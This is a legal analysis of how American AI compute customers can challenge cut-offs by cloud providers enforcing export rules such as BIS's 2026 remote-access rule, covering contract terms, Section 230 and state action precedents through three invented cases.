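# Public-law accountability for privately enforced compute restrictions

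## How a public restriction becomes a private cut-off

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from specialized chips in data centers. Large data centers cost so much to build that many AI developers rent compute instead. A compute provider is a company that rents out or hosts compute, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or a lesser-known data center operator. A cut-off occurs when a provider refuses, suspends or ends a customer's access.

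Governments increasingly rely on providers to decide who may use large amounts of compute. In the United States, the main instrument is export control, the rules on which goods and technology may go to which foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces those rules. BIS deals with the companies that make, ship and operate chips. Most people who rent chips deal only with those companies. A company that applies a public restriction to its own customers is a private enforcer, whether officials ordered, pressed or merely encouraged it to do so.

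The customer's legal position depends largely on whether the government or a cloud company cut off its compute. The US Constitution forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and some chance to be heard. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets people ask a court to review a federal agency's actions. Neither generally applies to a cloud company, so a customer may lose its compute without notice, reasons or an appeal, even where the restriction began with the federal government.

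### What a provider can see and do

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued for using compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. They used the term "compute provider" for any firm that makes computing resources available for building or running AI, including one that supplies only its own AI teams. They excluded services that offer access only to a finished model.

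They gave providers four roles. As a securer, the provider protects the models and data on its machines from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it keeps high-level records of who used how much compute. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is, what kind of work the chips are doing, and whether a model has any license the law requires. As an enforcer, it restricts access for customers that break the rules, for instance by refusing to run an unlicensed model or by disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Only the enforcer role involves cutting customers off, but a provider can hardly do that sensibly without the records and checks.

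Providers can do much of this without new technology, because they already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could probably use these to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, and to measure how much compute each used. A provider cannot establish what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without looking at the customer's code and data.

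Other industries have worked this way for a long time. Airlines check identities and deny boarding, and banks keep records and stop suspicious payments. Compute is distinctive because so few companies can supply it at the largest scale. That makes providers attractive as enforcers, since a regulator has only a handful of firms to deal with, but it also means that a customer turned away by one provider may have few alternatives.

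### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The clearest American example so far is BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule binds at once, and the agency takes comments afterwards, in this case for 60 days. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment beforehand. The rule's authorship is also a little unusual, since BIS (2026) described it in a press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

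The rule narrows a gap that BIS had left open. In 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent access to one in a third country. The new control attaches to the chip and reaches the rental service that way, so BIS has not dropped its old position altogether.

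A party needs a license to export an advanced AI chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country if the party knows the chip will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of compute, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country that BIS lists in "Country Group D:5". The group contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS decides license applications case by case. Because the requirement applies to exports and transfers abroad, it mainly affects data centers outside the United States, though American companies run many of these.

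A sale can also be lawful when it is made and need a license later. If a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, and the volume is significant, its owner or operator has to apply for a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), another law firm's alert, points out that this holds even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. This is probably the most important step in the rule for accountability, because a provider's choice of customers may need the government's permission.

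The export regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does, to include awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. BIS may infer that awareness from a company's conscious disregard or deliberate avoidance of facts, so a provider gains nothing by not asking who its customers are. For a sale, the relevant knowledge is what the company has at the time of the transaction.

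BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, which includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or Group D:5. This inquiry is wider than the license requirement. The license requirement covers a Dublin software company owned by a Cayman Islands holding company that belongs to a Shenzhen-based group, because the software company's ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The headquarters test does not cover an independent Dublin company in which a Chinese investor holds a 20% stake, but the provider still has to look into the stake and judge its significance.

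Providers already serving covered customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that has to keep buying new chips. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments contestable, so a provider cannot be sure that its past conduct is safe.

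BIS exempted one type of work, commercial recommender systems, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Online shops and social media companies use these systems to choose what to show people. The customer must use the compute only for that purpose, and the exemption carries reporting duties, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). It is not obvious how a provider could confirm exclusive use. Based on Heim and colleagues' account of what providers can see, telling a recommender system from another kind of model might well require looking at the customer's code. Many providers will probably have to take the customer's word or turn the customer away.

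All this gives providers a reason to over-enforce, which means cutting off customers whom the public rule does not require them to cut off. A provider that wrongly keeps a covered customer risks its supply of chips, while one that wrongly drops a customer the rule does not cover loses a single account. The rule is only weeks old, and nobody yet knows how common over-enforcement will be. But some legal advice already leans towards caution. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the rest.

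### How much compute is 12,000,000 TPP?

A "significant" volume of compute is anything above 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance, or TPP. BIS brought in this measure with its 2023 chip rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The idea is to rate a chip by how many calculations it can do each second and how much numerical detail each calculation carries. The formula is:

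TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, which is the basic step in running a neural network. The formula doubles this figure because chipmakers count that step as two operations. The doubled figure is the speed printed on a chipmaker's data sheet, so TPP is that speed multiplied by the bit length, which is the size of the input numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

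Nvidia's H100, for example, has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives about 15,800 TPP per chip, so 12,000,000 TPP is about 760 chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a note on an earlier chip rule, equated 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also comes to 15,800 each. The table repeats this calculation for other Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds. The Rubin row uses the 4-bit training speed that Nvidia announced.

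| Chip | Trillion operations per second × bit length | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 989 × 16 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 2,250 × 16 | 36,000 | about 333 |
| Rubin | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | about 86 |

The threshold is a fixed number, so it covers smaller installations with each generation of chips. With Rubin chips, it is little more than one 72-chip rack. It is also low by the standards of frontier AI. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 of data centers with tens of thousands of AI chips. The threshold may be this low because BIS wants to stop covered companies from running advanced models as well as training them, and running a model can take far less hardware. Still, many of the customers the rule affects will be medium-sized businesses with no plans to train a frontier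 model.

The total runs across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data as one system, so a provider cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer over several linked buildings. It is less clear whether each customer has its own total, because BIS writes in one place of a significant volume for "an entity" and in another of significant volumes for "companies". If the total covers all of a data center's covered customers together, a company that rents 50 chips could lose them because of what the other customers rent.

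### Who takes part in the licensing process

The parties to a license application are the government and the applicant, meaning whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. For a data center that is already running, the applicant is normally the owner or operator. BIS took a similar approach in its guidance on the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that was never enforced and that the November rule formally rescinds. BIS directed the party that owned the chips to apply for a data center's authorization, while recognizing that other parties might provide the security or use the compute.

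The customer is not a party to the process, and someone else supplies the information about it. For example, under a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, BIS required the applicant to list every remote user located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Russia or any of six other places. The company receiving the chips also had to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks, the kind of identity screening that banks do, to keep unauthorized users out. BIS and other agencies then based their decision on those papers.

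A customer can be the whole reason BIS refuses a license and still have no part in the decision. The export regulations direct BIS to write to the applicant when it intends to refuse, so the customer learns of it from the provider, if at all. Like anyone else, the customer can send BIS a comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, but commenting on the rule in general does not help a company that only wants to show that the provider is wrong about who owns it.

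### Earlier attempts, and Congress

Officials and legislators had tried to enlist compute providers before. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies, and the foreign firms that resell their services, identify their foreign customers. Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and reported any foreign customer that trained a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. Commerce could have barred or restricted the accounts of particular foreign persons. Heim and colleagues saw this proposal as the beginnings of the record keeper's role and wanted to extend it to domestic customers working at frontier scale. The reporting duty came from President Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identification duty rested on an earlier order, from January 2021, but Commerce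 appears never to have issued a final rule.

California's legislature went further in SB 1047, an AI safety bill it passed in 2024 that would have written the enforcer's role into statute. When a customer wanted enough compute to train one of the very large models the bill covered, anyone operating a large "computing cluster" would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have needed to be able to promptly shut down whatever the customer was using to train or run models.

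SB 1047 would have covered only clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, a much higher threshold than BIS uses now. In 16-bit arithmetic, BIS's threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, about 130 times lower. The comparison is rough because SB 1047 measured the whole cluster, while BIS measures the part that covered customers can use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, the narrower law that California enacted a year later, imposes duties on AI developers but not on cluster operators.

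In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority. The bill would amend the 2018 export control statute so that BIS could regulate remote access to a controlled chip without first having to find an export or a transfer. It went to the Senate and does not appear to have become law. For now, the restriction on renting compute rests on a rule that an agency issued without first taking public comment, under a statute that Congress wrote with the movement of goods and technology in mind.

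### Three cases and the accountability problem

Three invented cases test the law. In each, an American provider cuts off an American customer who thinks the provider has made a mistake.

In case A, a rule requires the cut-off. Alder Robotics, a California company, rents 1,000 H100 chips in a data center in Malaysia. It began renting them before the November rule. At 15,800 TPP each, the chips total 15,800,000 TPP, which is above the threshold. The provider's ownership records list a Shenzhen group as Alder's ultimate parent. The provider applies for a license, but BIS has not decided by 17 February 2027, so the provider ends the service. Alder responds that the Shenzhen group sold its controlling stake months ago and that the records are out of date.

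In case B, a compute provider cuts off a customer after a phone call from a government official, without a written order. The customer, Birch Lab, is a Massachusetts nonprofit that publishes its AI models for anyone to download. It trains them in a data center in Virginia, and no rule restricts what it does. A Commerce Department official calls the provider's general counsel, says that Birch's next release is a worry, and also brings up the provider's own pending export licenses. Two days later the provider suspends Birch's account, citing a "risk review".

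In case C, the provider acts under its own safety terms, which forbid high-risk biological work. Cedar Bio, a startup in Texas, uses AI to design proteins. An automated check flags Cedar's account, and an employee of the provider closes it. The terms draw on voluntary government guidance, but no rule requires them and no official has ever mentioned Cedar.

The provider is not part of the government, which is an obstacle for all three customers. Constitutional rights such as due process and free speech bind government, and the APA binds agencies, which it defines as authorities of the US government. Alder can cite a rule, but BIS has made no decision about Alder, and a statute bars most court review of export-control decisions, which makes suing BIS even harder. An official was involved in Birch's case, but Birch has no order to challenge and may never find out about the call. Cedar can complain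 only about the provider.

One can reasonably defend cutting customers off without a hearing, but the defense is much weaker for Alder than for Cedar. Companies turn customers away all the time and owe them no hearing, and BIS could not hold one for everybody who rents a chip. Cedar's provider may also have a good interest of its own in not hosting dangerous biology. But if BIS itself had ordered Alder off the chips, Alder could at least have argued that the Constitution entitled it to notice and a chance to correct the record. It is hard to see why that argument should disappear because BIS put the duty on the provider.

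Under the state action doctrine, American courts sometimes treat a private company's conduct as the government's own. They also sometimes find that jawboning, meaning informal official pressure on a company to act against someone else, is unlawful. Both state action and unlawful jawboning are hard to prove, and a customer that has just been cut off will look first at its contract with the provider, which the provider usually wrote.

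## What a customer can claim under contract

A customer that loses its compute has some rights under its contract with the provider, even if no government body owes it anything. Providers promise little in their standard terms, however. A customer can sometimes recover its service or data by suing, but the judge or arbitrator will consider whether the provider followed the contract, not whether the restriction behind the cut-off was justified.

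### The standard terms of three large providers

Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), uses a single customer agreement for ordinary customers, and Google Cloud (2025) has a similar one. Microsoft divides its terms among a general customer agreement, product terms that include its acceptable use policy, and an Azure agreement from March 2019 that it still posts. The table uses the customer agreement for Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, so an American customer's agreement may differ in places.

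| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main grounds for immediate suspension | Security risk, possible harm to systems or other customers, possible liability, suspected fraud, material breach, non-payment | Protecting the service or other customers, suspected intrusion, legal requirement, breach of the use restrictions | Urgent security need, declined payment, risk of penalties under trade laws |
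| Notice before suspension in other cases | None beyond the notice of suspension itself | 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable use policy | 30 days for a material breach; "reasonable notice" under the acceptable use policy |
| Notice to end the contract without cause | 30 days | 30 days | 60 days, and current subscriptions run to the end of their term |
| Duty to give reasons | None stated | On request, unless the law forbids it | None stated |
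| Data after the service ends | 30 days to retrieve it, but not after termination for cause or at a government's request | Access ends unless another document provides otherwise | Under the 2019 Azure agreement, Microsoft may delete it if the customer has not resolved a suspension within 60 days |
| Internal appeal | None promised | None promised | None promised |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, except for willful misconduct or gross negligence |
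| Where an American customer brings a claim | Arbitration | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | Courts in King County, Washington, or in Ireland, depending on which Microsoft company it sues |

Big buyers often negotiate better terms. Google Cloud does not apply its standard terms to customers that have signed their own agreement offline. A company renting a thousand chips can probably insist on such an agreement, but a startup that clicked "accept" gets the standard terms.

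A customer cannot count on Google's 24 hours, even though they look like the best protection in the table. Google Cloud's use restrictions also prohibit any violation of the acceptable use policy, and Google may suspend a customer immediately for breaching those restrictions, so it can probably choose which procedure to follow. In September 2026 Google also gained the right to terminate immediately when it reasonably determines that a customer's material breach cannot be cured, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. AWS's updated agreement of August 2026, also recorded by ConductAtlas, keeps the wording on immediate suspension.

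AWS may terminate a customer's contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", so a government may be able to have a customer cut off without a legal order. AWS is much stricter about a customer's data, which it will disclose to a government only as far as the law or a "binding order" requires. Microsoft can suspend or terminate service if it reasonably believes that continuing would break trade laws, or would merely put it at risk of penalties under them.

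Many of these powers depend on what the provider "reasonably" believes or determines. An arbitrator can review whether the provider was reasonable, but a customer does not win just by showing that the provider was wrong. Alder Robotics, the company in case A, says that its Shenzhen parent sold the controlling stake months ago. If Alder never told the provider, the provider's belief about who owns Alder may have been false but reasonable. Alder has a much better claim if it sent the sale documents and nobody read them.

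A customer may recover little even for a clear breach. AWS and Google can each end the standard contract without cause on 30 days' notice. A provider that wrongly suspends a customer can give proper notice the next day, which leaves the customer with a claim for about a month of service. American courts read a duty of good faith into most contracts but are reluctant to use it to override a right the contract expressly gives. A customer that has reserved chips for a fixed term is in a stronger position if the reservation itself limits the provider's right to leave early.

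The contracts also limit damages. Suppose a startup paid its provider $600,000 over the past year and loses a $5 million contract because it cannot finish training a model. The startup can recover at most $600,000, and may not get even that, because all three companies exclude lost profits. AWS also excludes liability for the unavailability of its services. An order to restore the service, or at least to hand over the data, would often be worth more to the customer than damages. Google's terms preserve the right to seek such an order from a court, and an arbitrator can grant one against AWS.

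An AI developer's most urgent problem may well be recovering its data. A half-trained model can represent months of work and may exist only on the provider's machines. AWS makes customers responsible for their own backups. It normally leaves their data in place for 30 days after termination, but not when it terminates for cause or at a government's request. Customers are least likely to have had time to make copies in those cases.

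A publicity clause may also limit a customer's ability to complain publicly. AWS forbids customers to make any public communication about the agreement or their use of the service, and that term survives the end of the contract. AWS might never enforce it against a customer with a grievance, but a cautious lawyer would probably mention it.

### What happened in actual cut-offs

The best-known American case is *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's account just before midnight the next day. Over the previous weeks, AWS had reported 98 posts encouraging violence, and it had concluded that Parler could not police its site. Parler sued on 11 January, arguing among other things that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach.

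On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein of the federal court in Seattle refused to order AWS to restore the service. The contract contained a 30-day cure period, but it also let AWS act immediately when it had grounds to suspend, and Parler had not denied that material on its site broke AWS's rules. She noted that Parler was not making a First Amendment claim against AWS, a private company. Parler got back online in mid-February with a smaller host. It dropped the federal case in March and sued again in state court.

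Parler would do only slightly better under AWS's current terms. AWS can now terminate immediately for a breach only if the breach can't be remedied or has gone unremedied for 30 days after a suspension. But it can still suspend immediately, and for a social network, which needs to be online every day, suspension is not very different from termination.

Nayara Energy had a better result. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services four days later. Nayara said it had paid for its licenses in full, had received no warning and could not reach its own data. It went to the Delhi High Court and argued that Microsoft had no right to apply European sanctions to an Indian company in India. By 30 July Microsoft had restored the services, and it said it was talking to the EU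 about keeping them running.

The court never ruled on whether the sanctions required the cut-off, so the case is weak evidence about contract law. It is better evidence that a lawsuit can help when the customer can sue in its own country and the provider has a large business there. India also had an obvious interest in keeping a major refinery running. A small customer whose contract requires arbitration in the provider's home country has much less leverage.

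In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. *The Guardian* had reported in August that the unit, an intelligence agency called Unit 8200, was using Azure to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company had found evidence supporting parts of that report and that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. He said Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's content. This fits Heim and colleagues' view that a provider can learn a good deal from the records it already keeps.

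Microsoft discussed the decision with the ministry and left its other services running, which is consistent with the promise in Microsoft's product terms to suspend only as far as reasonably necessary. The ministry does not appear to have gone to court. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the August article, so the unit had weeks to prepare, while Parler had about a day. No outside body tested Microsoft's findings, and the same terms would have let it act on weaker evidence, even though most people who object to mass surveillance will think it was right in this case.

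Comparable public disputes over AI compute are hard to find. No customer appears to have publicly challenged a cut-off under BIS's November 2026 rule, though the grace period for existing customers has not ended. Some disputes may also never become public, because they will go to arbitration or the provider will decline to renew the contract.

### Does Section 230 protect the provider?

An American provider may have a defense outside the contract. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 statute, is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230(c)(2) also bars liability for action "voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict access to material that the company considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". AWS invoked it against Parler, but the judge refused the injunction without relying on it.

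The statute probably covers cloud companies, because its definition of a covered service includes systems that let many users reach a server. A compute cut-off less clearly restricts access to "material". AWS objected to Parler's posts, which are clearly material, but a provider that stops renting chips to a company because of its owners is not objecting to any particular material.

The provider's best reply is that software can be material too. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the federal appeals court for the western states applied a companion provision to a security company that had blocked another firm's program. A provider might therefore argue that a dangerous AI model, or the files used to build one, count as objectionable material. But in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court held that the immunity does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's software for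 anticompetitive reasons. This limit matters for compute because the largest cloud companies also develop AI models, or invest heavily in companies that do, and so may compete with their own customers.

The word "voluntarily" is also a problem. Alder's provider ended the service because it had no license to continue, which is hardly voluntary. Birch Lab, the nonprofit in case B, publishes models for anyone to download, so its work looks more like "material" than Alder's does. But Birch could argue that a provider acting on an official's hint about its own export licenses acted neither voluntarily nor in good faith. The immunity therefore seems poorly suited to most compute cut-offs, and providers will usually do better to rely on their contracts.

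### Why providers want discretion

Providers have good reasons to want broad discretion to restrict service. An AI system that spreads like a worm can do a lot of damage in 24 hours, and a thief using a stolen account can copy what they want in less. Advance notice gives a malicious customer time to move its work elsewhere, and a detailed explanation may teach it how to avoid detection next time. A provider with very many customers cannot investigate every alert before it acts, and it may face penalties if it keeps serving a customer it should have restricted.

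Freedom of contract also generally lets a business choose its customers, and few people would want a court to make a cloud company host a project it honestly considers dangerous. But Section 1981, a federal civil rights law, forbids racial discrimination in private contracts, so a provider applying BIS's rule could not lawfully drop a company because its founders are ethnically Chinese.

These arguments support suspending access quickly more than they support withholding an explanation afterwards. Once a customer has lost access to the chips, explaining why a week later usually does little harm, and neither does returning data that poses no danger. Google Cloud already promises to give the basis for many suspensions on request, and Microsoft's older Azure agreement limits a suspension to the minimum necessary part of the service. American providers could probably offer both without waiting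 for a legal duty to give reasons, like the one European law imposes on some services.

A provider's freedom to choose its customers is also easier to defend when a rejected customer can go elsewhere. Parler needed ordinary servers and found a new host in about five weeks. A company that needs a thousand advanced chips has fewer providers to choose from, and if every provider applies the same public rule to the same ownership record, a second provider is likely to refuse the company too.

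### Cedar Bio's claim

Cedar, the protein-design startup in case C, has little besides its contract on which to base a claim. It can first argue that designing proteins is not, in itself, the high-risk biological work that its provider's terms forbid. Plenty of ordinary drug research involves protein design, and courts often read an unclear term against the company that wrote it.

Cedar's better argument may be about how the provider reached its decision. Under terms like those of AWS, the provider would have to show a breach or a reasonable determination of risk. An employee who closed the account because an automated check had flagged it, without looking at what Cedar does, may not have made such a determination. The provider also closed the account when it could have suspended it. If Cedar could have fixed the problem, for example by moving one project elsewhere, immediate termination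 may have broken the contract. Under Google Cloud's terms, Cedar could ask for the basis of a suspension, but the terms give no such right when Google ends the contract.

If Cedar wins, an arbitrator might order the provider to return its data and perhaps to reopen the account. The provider could then close the account again on 30 days' notice, without needing a reason. It could also redraft its safety terms, which AWS, for example, can do by posting a new version. If the terms plainly cover Cedar's work, Cedar will probably lose even if the work is harmless, because an arbitrator has no power to decide that the government guidance behind those terms was too broad.

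## When a private cut-off counts as government action

A customer with a poor contract claim may do better by showing that the cut-off was the government's act. The Constitution then applies, and a judge can ask whether the customer should have had notice and a hearing, whatever the provider's terms allow. American courts rarely accept this argument. The "state" in "state action" means any level of government, and courts use much the same tests for federal agencies and state governments.

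*Lugar v. Edmondson Oil* (1982) set out the basic framework. A claimant must prove that the harm came from a right that government created or a rule that it imposed, and that the party responsible "may fairly be said to be a state actor". A claim against a company that applied only its own rules usually fails the first requirement, even if officials like what the company did. Courts have several tests for who is a state actor. The Supreme Court has conceded that the criteria "lack rigid simplicity", and lawyers tend to argue as many of the tests as they can.

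### The main tests

Under the public function test, a private party counts as government when it does something that government has traditionally and exclusively done, such as running elections. Few functions qualify. In *Manhattan Community Access v. Halleck* (2019), New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run the public-access channels on Manhattan's cable system. The nonprofit aired a film that criticized it, then suspended the film's two producers, who sued under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court ruled against them, 5–4, because both private and public organizations had long run such channels. The Court listed supplying electricity and administering insurance payments among the functions that do not qualify, so renting out chips almost certainly doesn't either.

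Government can also be responsible for a private decision that it compelled or significantly encouraged. In the leading case, *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), nursing home patients in New York had their care paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Committees of doctors decided that some patients could move to homes offering less care, and the state adjusted their benefits to match. The patients sued state officials for better notice and hearings. Although the state funded and regulated the homes, the patients lost because the doctors had used their own medical judgment. The Court said government is responsible only if it used coercive power or encouraged the decision so strongly that the choice "must in law be deemed to be that of the State".

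*Lugar* is the standard example of joint action, in which officials and a private party act together. Lugar ran a truck stop in Virginia and owed money to his supplier, Edmondson Oil. Edmondson told a court that Lugar might sell his property to avoid paying. Without hearing from Lugar, a clerk issued an order freezing the property, and the county sheriff carried it out. The Supreme Court treated Edmondson as a state actor because officials had helped it seize the property.

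However, the Court let Lugar argue only that Virginia's procedure itself denied him due process. He could not bring a constitutional claim that Edmondson had misused the procedure, because a company that breaks a state's rule is not carrying out the state's policy. This distinction matters greatly to a customer whose provider has misapplied a public rule.

The entwinement test asks whether public officials are so involved in running a private body that it is no longer really private. In *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001), a private association punished a school for breaking its rules on recruiting athletes. About 84% of the association's members were public schools, whose officials largely ran it, and its staff could join the state pension system. The Court held, 5–4, that the association was a state actor and the Constitution applied to it. A state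 actor has not necessarily violated the Constitution, however, and the association won six years later, when the Court found that it had violated neither free speech nor due process.

### The electricity customer

The closest precedent for a compute cut-off is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Company* (1974). Catherine Jackson lived in York, Pennsylvania, and bought electricity from Metropolitan Edison, a private utility. The company closed her account in 1970, saying she was behind on her bills, and opened another in the name of James Dodson, who also lived in the house. Dodson left in August 1971. The power stayed on, but nobody paid for it. Jackson said no bills came.

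Two months later, on 6 October, company employees came looking for Dodson. The next day another employee told Jackson that somebody had tampered with the meter. She denied knowing about it and asked to put the account in the name of Robert Jackson, who turned out to be her 12-year-old son. On 11 October the company disconnected her without further notice. Jackson sued for damages and for an order requiring the company to supply power until she had received notice, a hearing and a chance to pay what she owed.

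The customer had some good arguments that the cut-off was government action. Metropolitan Edison was heavily regulated and had at least a partial monopoly. State law required it to provide reasonably continuous service. The state utility commission had also let the company's filed terms take effect, including its right to disconnect customers who did not pay.

The Court rejected all of these, 6–3. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that regulation does not make a company's conduct the state's, even if the regulation is "extensive and detailed". The state had to be closely enough connected to the particular action Jackson was challenging. Her loss of power had little to do with any monopoly the state might have granted. The utility had the duty to supply electricity, and the state had never taken it on.

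The commission's approval of the terms did not help her either. It had held hearings on the company's prices but had never considered the disconnection clause. The majority said that a regulator's approval does not turn a company's practice into government action unless the regulator ordered the practice. Pennsylvania had allowed the company to disconnect her but had left that choice to the company.

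*American Constitutionalism*, a law textbook by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints two of the dissents alongside the majority opinion. Justice William Douglas objected that the majority had looked at each link between the company and the state separately instead of weighing them together. Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that the same reasoning would seem to let a utility refuse service to Black customers without violating the Constitution. He also saw little value in protecting the utility's freedom of choice when it was "the only electric company in town".

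### The injured workers

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Company v. Sullivan* (1999), also from Pennsylvania, is closer to a compute restriction in that the private companies were using a power that a statute had given them.

Pennsylvania required employers or their insurers to pay for injured workers' "reasonable" and "necessary" medical treatment within 30 days of receiving a bill. In 1993 it began letting insurers that doubted a treatment file a one-page form with a state bureau and stop paying while a private panel of health professionals reviewed the dispute. The bureau checked only whether the insurer had filled in the form correctly. If the worker lost the review, the insurer could keep withholding payment while the worker appealed to a judge. If the insurer lost, it had to pay the bill with 10% annual interest.

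Ten workers and two organizations sued state officials and private insurers, objecting that insurers could stop paying benefits without giving workers notice or a chance to be heard. A federal appeals court agreed that the insurers had become "an arm of the State" because they could not suspend benefits without the state's permission.

The Supreme Court reversed. The workers met the source requirement because the insurers were using a state-created procedure, but the insurers were not state actors. Pennsylvania permitted them to withhold payment but did not require it. Creating a legal remedy always encourages its use to some extent, and the Court declined to treat every such use as government action. It dismissed the bureau's handling of forms as "paper shuffling". The insurers also had not taken over an exclusive public function, because private insurers were already refusing to pay disputed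 bills before Pennsylvania had a workers' compensation law.

The workers' due process claim would have failed even if the insurers had been state actors. State law entitled the workers only to reasonable and necessary treatment, so they had no property right in payment for a treatment until someone decided that it met that standard.

*Jackson* and *Sullivan* weaken the claim of a customer whose provider had a choice, but they do much less damage to the claim of a customer like Alder, whose provider had to obey a rule. The majority in *Jackson* implied that an order from the regulator would have made a difference, and the Court in *Sullivan* stressed that the insurers' decisions depended on private judgments, not on standards the state had set.

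### Where encouragement was enough

*Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) is the best precedent for customers. It concerned federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railroad workers. One set required private railroads to test employees after certain accidents. Another merely allowed tests in other situations, such as when supervisors reasonably suspected an employee was under the influence. Labor organizations argued that both kinds of test violated the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

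The Court readily held that the Fourth Amendment applied to the compulsory tests, because a railroad that carried them out did so "by compulsion of sovereign authority". It also rejected the government's argument that the optional tests were private because no railroad had to do them. The rules overrode state laws and union agreements that stood in the way of testing, and a railroad could not bargain away its power to test. The government could receive some of the samples and results, and an employee who refused a test had to leave the work that the rules covered. Together, these features showed that the government strongly preferred testing and wanted access to the results.

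As in *Brentwood*, the claimants still lost in the end. The Court held that the tests were reasonable searches.

*Skinner* is hard to reconcile with *Sullivan*, since in both cases government gave private companies a power and let them decide whether to use it. The best explanation is probably that the railroad rules favored one outcome, while Pennsylvania was largely neutral about whether an insurer disputed a bill. The BIS rule looks more like the railroad rules, because it penalizes a provider for keeping a covered customer without a license but not for dropping a customer by mistake.

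### The platform cases

Most of the recent decisions concern social media, because users often suspect that officials got their posts removed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *O'Handley v. Weber* in 2023. California's Secretary of State had flagged one of Rogan O'Handley's tweets about elections as disinformation, using a portal Twitter had built for such reports. Twitter limited access to his tweets and later suspended his account. The court held that Twitter had applied its own rules after a request "with no strings attached".

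The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *Children's Health Defense v. Meta Platforms* (2024). Children's Health Defense is a nonprofit that campaigns against vaccines. From 2019, Meta put warnings on the nonprofit's Facebook posts, banned it from buying advertisements and disabled its "donate" button, which had brought in more than $40,000 that year. The nonprofit blamed pressure from federal officials and members of Congress.

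The majority held that the harm came from Meta's own policy. Federal officials' talk of containing "misinformation" was too vague to be a rule that Meta had to follow. Joint action required an agreement on specific steps, and a shared belief that vaccines are safe did not meet that requirement. Letters from legislators did not compel Meta to act, because they neither required a particular action nor threatened a penalty, and a single legislator has no power to regulate a company. The court added that an official with direct power to investigate or punish a company is more likely to be coercing it.

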